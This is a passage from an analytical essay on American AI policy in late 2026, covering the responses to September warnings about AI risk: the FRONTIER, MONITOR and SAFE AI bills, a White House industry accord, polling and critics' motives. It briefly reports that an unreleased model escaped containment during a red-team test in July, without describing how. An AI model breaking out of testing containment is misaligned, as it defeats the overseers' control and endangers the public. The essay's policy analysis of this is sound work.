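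The bill is much more precise than most of what members proposed in September. A company could work out whether the law applied to it, and an official would know whom to consult before ordering a shutdown. The bill also had a Republican sponsor from the start. But it has made no more progress than the vaguer ideas. In late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, although Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the end of the year.

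The text also doesn't fit the incident very well. Companies don't have to report incidents that occur during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the law covers only systems that a company offers to others. As Broadband Breakfast points out, the break-in began during a test and involved an unreleased model, so the law might not have applied to it.

Tests merit some exemption because testers deliberately provoke dangerous behaviour and should not have to report every success. Exempting only tests that stay contained would spare testers those reports while still requiring reports of escapes. The July bill shows that legislators can respond to a real event with exact numbers and still miss part of what went wrong.

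How much the break-in influenced the bill is also unclear. Lieu and Moran would have struggled to write such a detailed bill in two days, but they may have started the week before, when Hugging Face announced the attack. Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced the FRONTIER Act on the same day, with five original cosponsors, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported. That bill grew out of a draft published in June, so the break-in cannot explain its origin.

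The comparison is only suggestive because it rests on one event and one set of warnings. It fits the Engagious focus groups, in which an account of the same break-in worked better than warnings from company leaders. Republicans may find an attack easier to accept as a reason for rules because they can investigate it without trusting anyone's forecast. However, legislators already knew about the July attack when they heard the September warnings, and they might have reacted less strongly if the warnings had come first.

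### Panic, profits and existing law

Wimbish and Dayen thought the government could use existing laws against dangerous AI instead of panicking. Michael Lind made a similar case in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* (2026). He argued that AI is a tool with different uses in medicine, commerce and defence, so existing laws can handle it with some changes. He noted that Trump and Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission under Biden, had both recently stressed existing law.

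Khan's position was less like Trump's than Lind suggests. She wrote that officials could already charge companies that release dangerous products, but that government "can and must pursue any new efforts" at the same time. Her point is useful because enforcement can begin at once, while a new regulator could take years. But existing product law mostly applies after release, so it offers less protection against an unreleased system that escapes from a test, as OpenAI's did in July.

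The comparison with Covid-19 only partly supports Lind. He warns that rushed regulation is bad regulation, and Britain's first lockdown was rushed, but the inquiry blamed this on ministers' earlier delay. Legislators who worry about hasty AI laws therefore have a reason to study the options early, while they still have time to reject bad ones.

Other critics suspected the companies' motives, as critics of the 2023 warnings had. Ted Cruz told Raw Story that large companies seemed to be asking the government to "lock us into market dominance" (*'I'm not buying it'*, 2026). Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wondered whether the companies were creating demand for security products they could sell later. Rick Scott of Florida said anyone with a family should not build something that would kill them.

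Amodei had a commercial interest in the outcome. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and doubted that the industry should regulate itself. A slowdown might protect Anthropic's lead. Wimbish and Dayen instead suspected that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted to slow down because they were spending so much. They also objected to Amodei's suggestion that the largest companies coordinate, which they called "cartelization". Altman and Elon Musk both welcomed Amodei's plan, which is unlikely to have reassured Wimbish and Dayen.

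These suspicions don't fit Coxon well, since he gave up his equity and left the industry. He had also done what Scott said a worried person should do. The critics' objection to coordination is stronger, and it applies whatever the motives are. Competitors who agree to slow their research might reduce a real danger, but they could use the same meetings to fix prices or shut out rivals. Legislators would need a way to permit agreements to slow research while preventing this collusion.

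People who defend the warnings say that silence would mislead the public. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had always tried to inform people about AI's risks, even when critics accused it of hype, "doomerism" or regulatory capture. Hubinger estimates the chance of extinction at more than one in ten. If he told Congress only that AI presents "challenges", its members would underestimate how worried he is, and they might later be surprised to learn his real view from a leaked message or a resignation.

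However, a warning can be honest without using the most frightening wording. Coxon said developers believed that AI "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade, but "could" might mean a probability of 1% or 50%. Hubinger's figure is just as alarming and more informative. It would be more useful still if he explained how he reached it and how much different measures would reduce it. Surveys of AI researchers suggest that Coxon's claim about "the people building AI" describes some of them much better than others.

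### The White House response

The White House had begun to tighten its approach to AI before September. In a June order, it asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*).

On 15 September, the day after Trump's "hoax" post, Johnson said he and the president were summoning AI company leaders to the White House. Two weeks later the administration announced a new executive order and an agreement with the industry, Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. The vice-president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. A White House task force on AI adopted its charter in mid-October, according to Gold (2026) in *White House’s AI task force gets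 to work*.

The agreement had no deadlines until December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had promised to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. They also promised to have minimum standards for technical safety controls by the end of January, and to aim for a review by independent board members by then.

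The timing suggests that the warnings influenced the agreement, or at least hastened it, though the June order and the summer's break-ins might have led to a similar agreement anyway. Like the British AI Safety Institute, the agreement was quick and inexpensive to set up and is easy to change, and it could produce better information about risk. But the promises are voluntary, and the companies have set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December and release its next model before the auditor had examined anything.

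Trump's part in this also shows the risk of judging a campaign by what politicians say about it. Someone who stopped following events on 14 September would have concluded that the warnings had backfired with the president.

### Public opinion that autumn

In a Quinnipiac poll, 91% of Americans said the country should establish safety guardrails for AI, and 74% did not trust the leaders of AI companies. More than half expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Cruz and Scott shared the public's suspicion of the companies, but most people, unlike them, concluded from it that AI needed rules.

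These figures cannot show that the September warnings changed anyone's mind, because a majority of likely voters had already favoured safety measures in the AI Policy Institute's June poll. "Guardrails" is also vague. The 91% presumably include people who would be satisfied with voluntary audits and others who want a ban, so a legislator cannot use the number to choose between bills.

The warnings may have had more effect on how much attention AI received. Sanders said after the November elections that AI had become a major campaign issue across the country. He was campaigning for a pause at the time, so he had reason to emphasise this. One could check his claim against candidates' speeches and advertisements.

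### Three bills in December

Democrats will control the House from January 2027, and in November their members elected Lieu to a leadership post. By 4 December, Congress had three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ mainly in who does the testing and how much the government can require:

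| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main requirement | Evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Compliance with government safety standards |
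| Other powers | Government can block dangerous models | Government can refuse approval | Limits on how fast capabilities grow; developers liable for unintended harm to others |

All three would give officials better estimates of risk, because someone other than the developer would test the models. The SAFE AI Act goes furthest, since government staff would test a model before the company used it internally. That matters because the model involved in the July break-in was unreleased. But evaluators placed inside companies might come to depend on the goodwill of the people they work beside.

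Congress also has alternatives to compare, which British ministers lacked in March 2020. It could license models, rely on independent testers or send in its own. Hashim and colleagues welcome all three bills as a sign that vague promises have become "concrete bill text", but they prefer strong rules, so members will also need to hear from people who think the rules would do little good. As of late November, Trahan had still published only a section-by-section summary of her revised bill, so some details were missing.

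It is harder to say whether the burdens are proportionate. The burden of approval before release depends on whether it takes two weeks or a year. Licensing could also favour companies with large legal departments. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule might be fairer in this respect, since developers would pay for the harm their models cause, but an accident that a large developer could afford could bankrupt a small one.

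The SAFE AI Act's main weakness is timing. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would begin only after 18 months. The effective measure in the earlier worked example was worth 10 at a 5% risk and cost 4. If its protection started 18 months late and the risk were spread evenly over five years, it would cover 42 of the 60 months and be worth 7. If the same risk were spread evenly over just the next two years, it would cover only six of the 24 months and be worth 2.5, less than it costs.

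The sooner legislators expect a catastrophe, the more they should care about the emergency powers and the start date. Marks thought extinction could happen within a few years. But a regulator needs time to hire people who understand the models and to write sensible standards. Congress could partly address this by bringing the testing rules into force first and the more complicated rules later.

The draft SAFE AI Act contains ideas similar to the principles for legislation that Amodei proposed in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists these principles, which include evaluators inside companies and a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over AI research. The similarity does not make the bill a favor to Anthropic, which would have to pay for the harm its own models caused. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also argued that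 people can change the size of the risk through their choices. This argument and his list of remedies gave legislators the information about response efficacy that Coxon's best-known sentence had lacked.

The bills have become stronger but less bipartisan. Obernolte, who led the original FRONTIER Act, had not joined the revised version by early December. The original would have stopped states from adding certain new duties for AI developers, but Trahan now wants to keep stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor, and the MONITOR Act has none. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump could veto any that pass. Jacobson and colleagues found a similar party split over specific bills in their study of the states.

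Nobody can yet say how much the September warnings contributed to these bills. The sponsors had also seen the summer's break-ins, the White House agreement and an election that promised Democrats more power. Early drafts and staff emails could show when each sponsor began work and what evidence they used. For example, if the SAFE AI Act's limits on capability growth first appeared in a draft from August, Coxon's post cannot have inspired them.

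It may never be clear whether Coxon was right. If people are still alive in 2030, that will not prove the warning was unreasonable. Congress will have to choose between the bills before then, using whatever the auditors and testers have found.
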